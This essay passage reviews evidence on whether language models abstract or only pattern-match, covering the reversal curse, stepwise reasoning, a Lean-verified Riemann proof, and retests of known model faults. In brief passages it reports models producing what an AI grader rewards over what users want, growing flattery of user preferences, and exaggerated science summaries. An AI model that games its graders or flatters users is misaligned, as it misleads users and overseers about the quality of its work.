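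GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but when Berglund and colleagues gave it those parents and asked for their child, it was right only 33 per cent of the time. It could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name him as her son. The researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training data, so this is weaker evidence than the results with invented facts. The Tom Cruise example has since become well known, so it would be a poor test of a newer model.

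Models easily infer "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B", but they do not automatically make the same inference from facts learned in training. This is probably because a model trained on "Uriah Hawthorne composed 'Abyssal Melodies'" learns to predict the title from the name but is never trained to predict the name from the title.

Later work supports this explanation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in gaps in a text, got about 80 per cent right on a reversal task where Llama got none. A different training method raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on the same text with the word order reversed, keeping names intact. These models did far better than standard models on reversal tasks and,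 when trained on the same amount of original text, also did better on ordinary tests.

So the reversal curse is not a permanent limit on neural networks. But training on reversed text gives a model practice in the missing direction, so better results after this training don't show that the model has learned to infer one direction from the other.

### When prediction becomes step-by-step reasoning

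A model that learns by predicting the next token could learn whole solutions or the individual steps in them. *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari, 2026) argues that which of these it learns depends on how far back it has to look to choose the next token. If the last few tokens contain everything it needs, it can learn each step separately and combine the steps in new ways. If it needs the whole preceding text, it tends to rely on overall resemblance to its training examples.

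Steps are easier to learn because there are far fewer of them. Suppose a solution passes through 20 stages, with two possible situations at each. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible solutions, but only 76 steps from one situation to the next (four between each pair of neighbouring stages). In the paper these steps are edges in a network called a de Bruijn graph. Nadgir and colleagues prove that

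expected number of examples needed ≤ number of steps ÷ share of solutions left uncovered

A solution counts as covered if each of its steps appears in at least one example. A learner would need at most 1,520 random examples (76 ÷ 0.05) to cover 95 per cent of the solutions here.

The team tested the idea by training a small Qwen model to solve equations such as −4(2x + 13) + 10 = −122. One version wrote each operation, such as "subtract 10 from both sides", followed by the resulting equation, and got 97.3 per cent right. Another wrote only the operations and got 58.7 per cent. A third gave the answer with no reasoning and got 56.4 per cent. Writing the operations therefore helped very little unless the model also wrote the resulting equations.

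The researchers then replaced some operations in the reasoning with random ones. When each operation had a 20 per cent chance of being replaced, the version that wrote equations got 333 problems right, while the version that wrote only operations got 473. The operations-only version scored higher because its written steps had less effect on its answers, not because it reasoned better. It often reached correct answers through incorrect steps.

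A similar pattern appeared in a task that required the model to track what each character in a story believed. The model scored 86.6 per cent when it tracked every belief and 43.8 per cent when it retold the story at nearly the same length, so extra length alone could not explain the benefit.

Real reasoning models seem to work in local steps too. Nadgir and colleagues limited two Qwen3 models to the question and their most recent tokens, about a tenth of their usual reasoning. The models kept roughly 90 per cent of their accuracy on school arithmetic and 80 per cent on competition mathematics. On difficult science questions, the smaller model kept only 65 per cent.

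Two of the paper's results favour the sceptics. In one, the equation solver's accuracy fell significantly once problems needed more than 12 operations, the most in its training. In theory, a model that has learned all the steps can solve longer problems than those it was trained on.

In another test, the team disguised its artificial sequences by renaming the symbols differently in each stretch. A learner that worked out the renaming would have needed no extra examples, but the transformers needed many more, in line with the number of new surface patterns. They could combine steps they had seen, but did not find the simpler underlying structure.

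### A solver that cannot finish a solved puzzle

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles round a four-by-four grid until they are in order. Each training example was a scrambled board followed by the moves a conventional program used to solve it. After a million examples, the model solved 99.9 per cent of new random boards. There are more than ten trillion possible boards, so it can't have memorised them.

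Bhatia then gave the model a board that was one move from solved. It made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97 per cent.

Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of being solved, so a million training examples would probably include none. Every training solution still passed through a board one move from solved, so the model was trained on the final move a million times, but never as the first move after a written board.

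This failure closely resembles the one in Marcus's experiment. People understand that the right move depends on the board, however it came about, but the model learned a method that works on trillions of boards and still depends on where in a solution the board appears. Its training examples, like those of the weaker equation solver, listed only moves. If they had also shown the board after each move, the nearly finished board would have appeared in them a million times, and the model might well have solved it.

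### Memorised cases, heuristics and rules together

Memorised cases, rules of thumb and general rules can all exist in one network. Nanda's network contained memorised sums and a general method at the same time. The Cohere models drew on particular documents for facts and on methods for mathematics. Most people also combine memory and method, remembering that 7 × 8 is 56 but using a procedure to work out 47 × 86.

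This rules out the strongest version of the pattern-matching view, in which a model only recombines stored answers, but not a weaker one. The reversal curse and the unsolved easy board both show that what a model learns can be closely tied to the form of its training examples, even when it handles an enormous number of new cases.

Goodfire's addition mechanism is the best evidence that models learn general rules, because the same machinery works for numbers, days and months. But none of these studies shows that such rules usually extend far beyond the cases a model was trained on, and the equation solver's trouble with longer problems suggests that they sometimes don't.

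This mixture best fits the view that models generalise less well than people, which predicts shared mechanisms with a limited range. The support is modest, because almost any mixture would fit that view. These experiments also did not measure how people would do after the same training.

The most useful next test would be on models that write rules down, as Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. Nadgir and colleagues replaced an equation in their solver's reasoning with one from another problem, and the version that wrote every equation usually went on to solve the new one, so its written steps were evidently part of the computation. A company with access to Astra's reasoning could change a rule in the model's notes mid-game and see whether its next moves follow the altered rule.

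## New mathematical proofs as evidence

In almost every test so far, somebody knew the answer before the model tried the problem, so the answer could have been in the model's training data. That can't happen with a problem nobody has solved. A forgotten paper sometimes turns out to solve a supposedly open problem, but this is very unlikely with a famous one.

Even when a proof is new, the model's training data may have included every method the proof needs, along with other people's unfinished attempts. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematics account on Mastodon, quotes a mathematician whose draft paper went online in January 2025 without his knowledge. He understands that AI models were drawing on it eighteen months later, although outsiders can't check this.

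Solving an open problem is also much harder than answering a difficult exam question. FrontierMath, from the research institute Epoch AI, contains both kinds. In its hardest tier of questions, Tier 4, the writers already know the answers, and the best score in July 2025 was about 5 per cent. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the only one that no AI had solved before. But in a FrontierMath run on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, Astra solved 2 of 68 within a fixed budget. Everyone who had tried those 68 problems had failed, so the low score does not show poor ability, and the two successes are unlikely to come from memorised answers.

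### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts 706 significant results among them. Many came with computer-checkable proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) reports that he downloaded all the Lean proofs and found them internally consistent, though he did not understand any of them. A check like his can find a faulty step, but someone who knows the field still has to confirm that each theorem matches the manuscript's claim.

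The number of successes is also hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts. At Astra's rate on the Erdős problems, 722 solutions would take about 24,500 attempts. The real number could be much lower, because OpenAI used a different model and may have chosen easier problems. Even a success rate of 3 per cent would be far higher than a model could achieve by repeating stored answers, but the published results would then overstate how well the model does on a typical open problem.

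### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which begins as a sum:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann proposed that these other points all have a real part of ½.

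Their positions determine how far the number of primes can stray from a smooth estimate. There are 78,498 primes below a million, for example, and the estimate is about 78,628. If the hypothesis is true, the estimate for any number *x* above 2,657 is wrong by less than

√x × ln x ÷ 8π

For a million, this limit is 550.

Levent Alpöge and Claude worked on their proof for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science (2026). They built on a proof that Sergei Stepanov found in 1969 for a similar statement in a simpler setting, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov proved an upper limit on the number of solutions to an equation by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero ten times over, there can be at most 100 solutions.

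A zero of a polynomial is repeated exactly when the polynomial's derivative is also zero at that point, so calculus can be used to detect repeated zeros. Whole numbers have no derivative, so mathematicians could not apply the same argument to them directly.

### Who did what

Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge's announcement at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says he set out to combine two ideas from a toy version of the problem and guided the work to the right setting for this. He says this led "us" to a chain of theta lifts, which are transformations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift plays the role of one repetition of a zero in Stepanov's proof.

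Claude suggested that the chain should have √*X* lifts for a sum over the primes up to *X*, or 1,000 lifts when *X* is a million. Alpöge writes that there were tens of such moments and that this one will make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* credits Alpöge with finding the chain, but Alpöge writes "us", which leaves open who found it.

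The only evidence for this division of labour is his own account, and his employer was about to make its stock market debut (Mint, 2026). He admits that he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense". IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) lists higher-rank automorphic forms as one field he has not mastered. His lack of expertise makes his account of Claude's ideas less reliable, but it is also a reason to believe that the ideas were Claude's, because he could hardly have supplied mathematics he did not know.

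Another possible source was Alessandro Masullo, a mathematician in Rome who had shared a long draft of his attempted proof with colleagues months earlier. But Off the Kuff reprints a statement in which Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, says Masullo's approach is completely different. Masullo also avoided AI, partly because he did not trust it with his ideas.

### Checking 17 million lines

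Lean can check that an argument proves a theorem, but not that the theorem means what its name suggests. Someone could prove an easier statement and call it the Riemann hypothesis. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported adding a formal statement of the hypothesis to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. They did this more than a year before the proof, so they could not have worded the statement to suit it.

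The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement was right, that the code compiled and proved exactly this statement, and that the proof was valid. Several independent programs checked the proof, in case one of them had a bug. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that, given the usual axioms of set theory, they can't accept a false proof.

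The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and help to count primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out that the proof does not cover every function for which mathematicians expect a similar result.

Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released the 76,000-line version on 25 November, along with a version of about 300,000 lines meant to be easier to read. According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, they shortened the proof by replacing each definition with its full contents to get one long, flat argument. They then looked for simplifications that cut across the original files and repackaged the result. Some parts needed entirely new arguments. Other people had tried deleting code that the final theorem did not use, but this removed only about 8 per cent, and what remained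 would not compile.

Mathematicians still don't have a complete, readable proof that has been reviewed. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has checked the short version by computer and is writing an explanation with help from three AI systems. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that his second draft had 265 pages and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

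### New ideas or old ones combined

Judging whether the proof contains new concepts is harder than establishing that it is correct. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement in which the zeros stay away from real part 1 but need not have real part ½. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found many familiar ideas in it. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, he says that people had "toyed with" many of these ideas but had lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put them together. His first impression of the full Riemann proof was that it used something completely different.

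Other evidence suggests that Claude combined existing mathematics. According to ITHome, the final argument takes up only 6.6 per cent of the original code. The rest builds tools for it, many of them established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib. Most of what Claude wrote was evidently not new mathematics, though a small share of the code could contain the important new idea.

Some of Claude's earlier results also relied on other people's work. In an October post, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes the mathematician Alvaro Lozano-Robledo complaining that someone had to reverse-engineer examples found by Claude to discover that they used work by Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun. His main complaint was about credit, but the case shows that a model can produce a new result by a known method without making this clear.

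Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, said in March 2026 that for the Riemann hypothesis to be proved, probably either "a new type of mathematics has to be created" or somebody must find a new connection between previously unconnected areas, according to Understanding AI. By that standard, combining existing ideas in a new way can be as much of a breakthrough as inventing a new concept.

Rubinstein's 15-step outline describes a connection of this kind, linking the distribution of primes with elliptic curves and theta functions, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. One of its central ideas compares how divisible certain objects are with how large they can be. In the simplest case, a non-negative whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 must be 0.

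The broader analogy between whole numbers and Stepanov's polynomials is much older than Claude. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, says in IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* that a proof people understood would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone". People had therefore already supplied much of the dictionary, but experts who knew it well did not expect a proof soon. Tao had recently suggested 2050, and a week before the announcement the forecast on the site Metaculus was still 2035. So even if the proof only combined known ideas, it was far from obvious how to combine them.

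### What search can explain

A sceptic could accept all this and still say that Claude tried huge numbers of arguments until Lean accepted one. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) compares Alpöge's discovery to finding a book in an imaginary library of every possible book and taking it off the shelf. He later agreed that this wording wrongly suggests a lack of agency.

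Searching such a library at random would take far too long. If a proof has 20 steps, with ten valid moves available at each one, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences, and trying a million a second would take over three million years. Lean can't narrow these down, because it rejects only invalid moves, and a valid move can still be useless. Alpöge or Claude must therefore have judged which steps led towards the theorem.

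The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, says this might be mathematics' "Move 37" moment, referring to a famously unexpected move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016. AlphaGo searched through possible moves, but it relied on trained networks to judge which moves and positions were promising. If Claude worked in a similar way, its success depended on learned judgement as well as search.

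It is unclear how general that judgement is. A model could have learned which arguments tend to work in number theory without learning anything that helps in other fields. Alpöge also chose the direction, so we can't tell from the proof whether Claude could have chosen it. Anthropic could test this by giving Claude the literature as it stood on 1 October, with no guidance from a number theorist, and seeing whether it found the same approach. The test would need a model whose training ended before the proof was published.

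### Would human discoveries pass?

If recombining known methods counts as real discovery when people do it, it should also count when a language model does. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, the only other Millennium problem solved before 2026, with a method that Richard Hamilton had developed for the purpose. Perelman had to find new ideas to make it work, and nobody dismisses his proof because Hamilton supplied the starting point. Stepanov's part in Claude's Riemann proof is likewise no reason to dismiss it.

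Some critics instead judge the proof by whether people learn anything from it. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University, who says that the question in mathematics is "why?" and that "this doesn't answer it at all". James Maynard, a Fields medallist, thinks that once mathematicians understand the proof, it could rank among "the absolute pinnacles of mathematical results". Their views are similar, since Maynard's praise depends on the explanation that Radziwiłł finds missing.

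De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and argue that a proof has to give people insight. They accept that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes, so their objection doesn't depend on people being more rigorous. A commenter on Persiflage's post replied to similar criticism by pointing to the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose vast proof, he wrote, nobody understands in full. But human authors understood the individual parts of that proof as they wrote them, while in November nobody could yet claim to understand some of the parts Claude wrote.

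This is a serious complaint about the state of mathematics, but it provides little evidence about whether models can abstract. A network can have learned a general method even if nobody can explain it. Nanda's network, for example, had learned to add on circles before researchers worked out how. How easy a proof is to understand depends on its readers and presentation as well as on how its author found it.

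### Fields without a checker

Frequent errors matter less in mathematics than in most fields because software such as Lean can check proofs. If a model finds a correct proof in 1 per cent of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, 500 attempts have a 99.3 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of including at least one correct proof, which Lean will identify. Without a checker, someone who chose one of the 500 at random would have only a 1 per cent chance of choosing a correct proof.

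A checker helps during training too, because reinforcement learning can reward every valid proof. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about dangerous AI, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test" (quoted by Mowshowitz). Understanding AI, like Marcus, warns that this success may not carry over to other fields. It says a model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

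These predictions are compatible, but neither gives much reason to expect similar results in medicine, where testing one idea can take years and the outcome may still be ambiguous. Some skills a model learns from proofs, such as splitting a problem into parts, might help there, but a new proof is not evidence that they do.

Mathematicians could study this in their own field by checking a random sample of the manuscripts in OpenAI's release that have no Lean proofs. If nearly all of them are correct, the model can judge its own arguments well when no program checks them. If many contain serious errors, the successes in Lean depended heavily on the checker.

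## Whether newer models repeat the errors of older ones

A model that can find new proofs may still make its predecessors' mistakes. To see how often this happens, Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, went back to 50 widely cited findings about language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025. The two Stanford researchers repeated the original tests on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend line to each set of results and calculated how much of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026:

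relative effect = effect in new models ÷ effect in the original paper

They call a finding "expired" if this ratio is a fifth or less.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | Miscounting letters, failing at arithmetic in other number bases, inventing references, dropping a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | The reversal curse, trouble combining two known facts, invented names of software packages, some social biases |
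| Persists | 8 | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | Favouring a model's own writing, praising whatever the user prefers, picking "random" numbers unevenly |

Most of the findings that no longer hold are about things that models couldn't do. Of these, arithmetic in bases other than 10 is the most relevant to abstraction. In base 9, 27 + 62 is 100, because each column, including any carry, adds up to nine and carries one. A model that had learned only base-10 addition would write 89.

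Most of the findings that persist in newer models are not evidence that models can't generalise. For example, a model that gives its own essays higher marks is biased, but it may still be able to form a rule. The findings on the reversal curse and the trouble with combining facts have weakened, but they are harder for optimists to dismiss because they concern how models use what they have learned.

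Nature reported the results in November. The analysis appeared in a blog post and had not been peer reviewed, according to UA.News' summary of that report, *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, thinks publishing quickly was an advantage, because months of review would probably have made the results out of date.

A more serious limitation is that Queen and Zou reused the original set-ups. This is the right way to check whether a published result still holds, but developers have had years to train on those questions, so a model could pass the retest and still fail on a new version of the problem.

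### How long a fault lasts

According to UA.News, the faults that mostly disappeared took an average of about 16 months to do so. Models' tendency to overcomplicate simple arithmetic disappeared fastest, about six weeks after researchers described it. A tendency to describe Black women as resilient lasted more than three years.

The average is misleadingly low, because Queen and Zou calculated a time to expiry only for the 22 findings that had expired. It leaves out the other 28, which have lasted at least until now. If the papers behind those 28 were spread evenly over the three years, they would be about 28 months old on average. Including them at their present age would raise the average to

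(22 × 16 + 28 × 28) ÷ 50 = 23 months

and this is still too low, because none of the 28 has expired yet.

A chart in Губайловский's article for the Russian magazine TechInsider, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, avoids the problem. It shows about 60 per cent of the faults still visible two years after publication, so a typical fault lasts longer than two years. The magazine credits the image to Claude Opus 5.5, which is a reason to treat the percentage as approximate.

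Queen and Zou's trend line might also err in the opposite direction, by dating a fault's disappearance too late. The oldest model they retested came out in July 2024, so if a fault described in early 2023 was gone by then, they could not observe when it disappeared.

The verdict "expired" describes the trend across all the models, so the effect can still be strong in some of them.

### Invented references

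In 2023 William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT to write short literature reviews and then searched for every work it cited. With GPT-3.5, 55 per cent of the cited works did not exist, compared with 18 per cent with GPT-4. When Queen and Zou sent the same requests to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, these models rarely invented references, though some other models still did.

Meanwhile, fake references have become more common in published papers. Nature described an analysis of nearly 18,000 papers accepted by three computer-science conferences. It found at least one suspect reference in 2.6 per cent of the 2025 papers, up from about 0.3 per cent in 2024. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, told Nature that this is probably because more people use language models, including older ones. If a model invents half as many references but ten times as many people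 use it to write papers, there will be five times as many fake references.

Software can also remove invented references without any improvement in the model. Some academic search tools do this by first retrieving real papers and giving each one an identifier, as Tay (2025) explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. The model writes only the identifier after a claim, and ordinary code checks that it exists and replaces it with the full reference. Tay tested 100 references from such tools and found that almost none were invented. But the tools can still cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support, because the code checks only whether the paper exists.

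Language models still make up facts, even though their references have improved. Duke University Libraries' *It's 2026. Why Are LLMs Still Hallucinating?* (2026) reports that models still invent things, as they did in 2023. The post relies mostly on students' reports, but the retest partly supports it, since Queen and Zou found that errors about specialist subjects and invented software packages had lessened but not disappeared. If all these faults came from one missing ability, we would expect them to disappear together. Developers may have worked harder on references because wrong ones are easy to spot and embarrassing.

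### Letters and decimals

For a long time, the best-known language model error was saying that "strawberry" has two *r*'s. Queen and Zou now list letter miscounting among the expired findings, but the error persisted after models got "strawberry" right. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users found that it could give the right answer for "strawberry" and still say that "blueberry" has three *b*'s instead of two.

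GPT-5 usually counted letters correctly when it reasoned first, and its chess also improved greatly with more reasoning. So it had a method for counting letters but didn't always use it when answering quickly.

Another well-known error was saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, which many leading models did in the summer of 2024. The digits after the point look like the whole numbers 11 and 9, and in some settings it is right to read them that way. Version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9, and in a book of the Bible, verse 9:11 comes after 9:9. Researchers at the laboratory Transluce found that a small Llama model's neurons for Bible verses and for the attacks of 11 September were active while it compared such numbers. When they switched off the Bible neurons, the model made fewer mistakes.

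That makes the error look like a conflict between two rules rather than the lack of one, since the model has also learned how decimals work. A developer could hide the conflict by training on "9.11 or 9.9?", but it might reappear in a question that requires the comparison without asking for it. When GPT-5 came out, users reported an error of this kind: it sometimes solved 5.9 = *x* + 5.11 as −0.21 instead of 0.79. They posted screenshots, which show that the mistake could still occur but not how often.

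### Counting long rows of identical letters

In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan tested whether models still miscount when the letters are separate. They asked over a hundred versions of language models how many items were in lists such as "a, a, a, a, a". They gave each model 16 lists of random length within a range and moved on to longer lists if its error stayed below 5 per cent. They called the length at which a model stopped being reliable its counting capacity.

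Every model counted almost perfectly up to a limit, which was far below the amount of text the model could accept. Beyond that limit, the models gave round numbers such as 500 or 1,000, even when these were far from the right answer, rather than counts that were slightly too high or too low. Newer models could often count further than older ones. Using a different letter or separator changed the limit for several models, sometimes with little change in the number of tokens.

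Dai and Fan also looked inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google that made its first error at 27 items. They found a quantity in the network that rose linearly with the number of items until the answers went wrong. They compare this to running out of fingers to count on.

Tokenisation can't fully explain counting errors, but it may still explain why models miscount the *r*'s in "strawberry". A model that can count 26 separate letters should be able to count three *r*'s if it can locate them. There are most likely two problems, one with identifying the letters inside a token and another with keeping count over a long list.

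Dai and Fan conclude that models are "incapable of basic counting" and lack open-ended logical generalisation. The first claim is too strong, because the models count perfectly up to some length. People would also lose their place in a row of several hundred identical letters unless they marked them off, but they would know to do that. Models that could reason before answering often used several times as many tokens with little or no improvement, which is better evidence for the second claim.

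The test also shows that the result of a retest depends on which questions it uses. Models no longer make the letter-counting error on the short questions that made it famous, but they still miscount longer lists.

### Telling a patch from a cure

In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Finlayson says that AI companies spend their time "producing models that respond to observed problems". When a failure is published, a company could train its model on the published question or generate thousands of varied exercises that teach it the general method, and either would correct the error.

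A tester can check whether a newer model has improved generally or only on a published question by giving it private variants written after its training. The tester should also give the variants to the older model, because some may be easier than the original. Suppose the older model gets both the published question and the variants right 10 per cent of the time, while the newer one gets the published question right every time and the variants 55 per cent of the time. The newer model has improved by 90 percentage points on the published question but by only 45 on the variants, so about half of the apparent improvement is general.

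The variants should differ from the original in several ways:

- For letter counting, they could use invented words and words much longer than "strawberry".
- For decimals, they could use other pairs such as 7.3 and 7.12, and problems that need the comparison as one step, such as sorting a list of prices.
- For references, they could ask about obscure subjects with web search turned off, since search could hide a fault that the model still has.

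If a model answered every variant of the published question correctly, that would be strong evidence that the fault is gone. A model that failed some variants might still have learned a general method that works only over a limited range, so the failures would not show that the developer had merely trained it on the published question. In that case, the variants would show where the method stops working.

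### Easy questions and confident mistakes

Lexin Zhou and colleagues studied the persistence of errors more broadly in a 2024 Nature paper, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They compared successive GPT, Llama and BLOOM models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and tasks such as reorganising information. People had rated how hard the questions were.

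Newer and larger models got more answers right, and they generally did better on questions that people found easier. But users could not rely on them completely at any level of difficulty. They also avoided fewer questions. Earlier models had often declined to answer or written something irrelevant, whereas later ones tended to give a plausible but wrong answer.

A model can therefore become more accurate and also make more mistakes. For example, an old model might get 40 out of 100 questions right, avoid 40 and get 20 wrong, while a new one might get 60 right, avoid 5 and get 35 wrong. The user gets more correct answers but also more wrong ones, and Zhou's team found that people often failed to notice the wrong ones.

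In early 2025, Joshua Vendrow and colleagues at MIT removed faulty questions from 15 existing benchmarks and found that leading models at the time still made mistakes on some of the simple questions that remained, including primary-school arithmetic.

The tendency to answer everything was easier to change. In September 2025 OpenAI compared two of its small reasoning models on a test of obscure facts. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1 per cent of the questions and got 75 per cent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 per cent and got 26 per cent wrong. It made fewer errors because it declined more often, as its share of correct answers fell slightly, from 24 to 22 per cent. This suggests that the trend Zhou's team found depended on how developers trained and scored their models, not on size alone.

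### The same mistakes at different companies

If models from competing companies make the same mistake, the cause may be something they share. Reiter (2026), in *Comparing performance of LLMs is not very interesting*, argues that a failure shared by several models may indicate a fundamental limit of the technology, even if the models are obsolete. His example is a study of how well three older models helped members of the public with medical questions.

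In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues measured how often more than 350 models made the same errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

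A third is a very low standard, though, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. If 75 per cent of errors go to one option, 15 per cent to another and 10 per cent to the last, two models choosing independently will agree

0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 60 per cent

of the time. People who fall for a well-designed trap will agree too. To find out whether models share a weakness of their own, researchers would need to compare them with people who got the same questions wrong.

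Faulty answer keys could also make accurate models appear to share errors. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will be counted as making the same mistake. As models improve, faulty keys will account for a larger share of their recorded errors.

These explanations probably don't account for everything. In 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more similar as their abilities improved, even after adjusting for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy.

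Shared training data is another likely cause. IBM's *Why every AI writes the same story about a lighthouse keeper* (2026) describes a Cornell study of 20,000 stories by four current models. The name Elias appeared in 26.5 per cent of the stories, often as the name of a lighthouse keeper. The article's introduction gives 88 per cent, but that figure is for a list of 11 words that includes Elias. The researchers suspect that the name came from 166 GPT-3.5 conversations in a public collection that developers reused for training, and that it spread as newer models were trained on older models' stories.

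Writing about Elias is a habit rather than an error, but an error could spread in the same way. It would then persist across companies and generations without being a limit of the technology, and cleaner data could remove it. Queen and Zou's results also suggest that a shared failure is not necessarily such a limit. Models from many companies used to invent references and miscount letters, and most leading ones have stopped.

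### When an old fault comes back

Newer versions of a model sometimes do worse on a particular task than older ones. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked two versions of GPT-4 whether various numbers were prime. VentureBeat reported in *Not just in your head, ChatGPT's behavior is changing, say AI researchers* that GPT-4's success rate had fallen from 97.6 per cent in March to 2.4 per cent in June.

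All the numbers in the test were prime, which made a change in the model's usual answer look like a catastrophic loss of ability. The March version nearly always answered yes and the June version nearly always answered no, so neither score showed that the model could tell a prime from any other number. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had become less capable.

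Other reports of decline are better supported. In 2025 Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared almost 5,000 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. According to Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, the models drew inaccurate conclusions in up to 73 per cent of cases. A typical exaggeration was to say that a treatment works in general when it had worked in one study. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reports that newer models were especially prone to exaggeration, and that asking for accuracy made exaggeration about twice as likely.

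Some faults shrink very slowly. Philippe Laban and colleagues found that models do worse when a user spreads a task over several messages instead of giving all the information at once. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the loss fell only from 39 to 33 per cent in newer models, though some lost just 10 to 20 per cent on Python programming tasks.

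The most recent complaint about a returning fault concerns OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. It was the first model to score 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, using the adapter that preserves its reasoning. Yet Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter, thezvi, that it has extreme difficulty working out what the user wants: "We thought those days were behind us". He also thinks it is too good at producing what an AI grader would reward, which may not be what the user meant.

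This is a commentator's opinion, based on his own impressions and on reactions he collected. Most of the reactions were negative, and the media company Every said that nobody on its team who tried the model had switched back to it. Several people who used it for mathematics or programming were delighted with it, though one supporter called its judgement worse than that of the leading Claude models. Astra scored 37.6 per cent, four times the previous best, on the part of an office-work benchmark that tests whether a model respects its users' wishes. It did so mainly because it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Mowshowitz doubts that this measures what he is complaining about, and he may be right, since a model can ask for permission and still misunderstand the job.

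## Repeating a mistake within one conversation or task

Old mistakes can return in newer versions of a model, or within minutes in the same version. Ilya Sutskever gave Patel the example of a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model apologises, fixes it and introduces a second bug. When the programmer points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first, and the two bugs can keep alternating.

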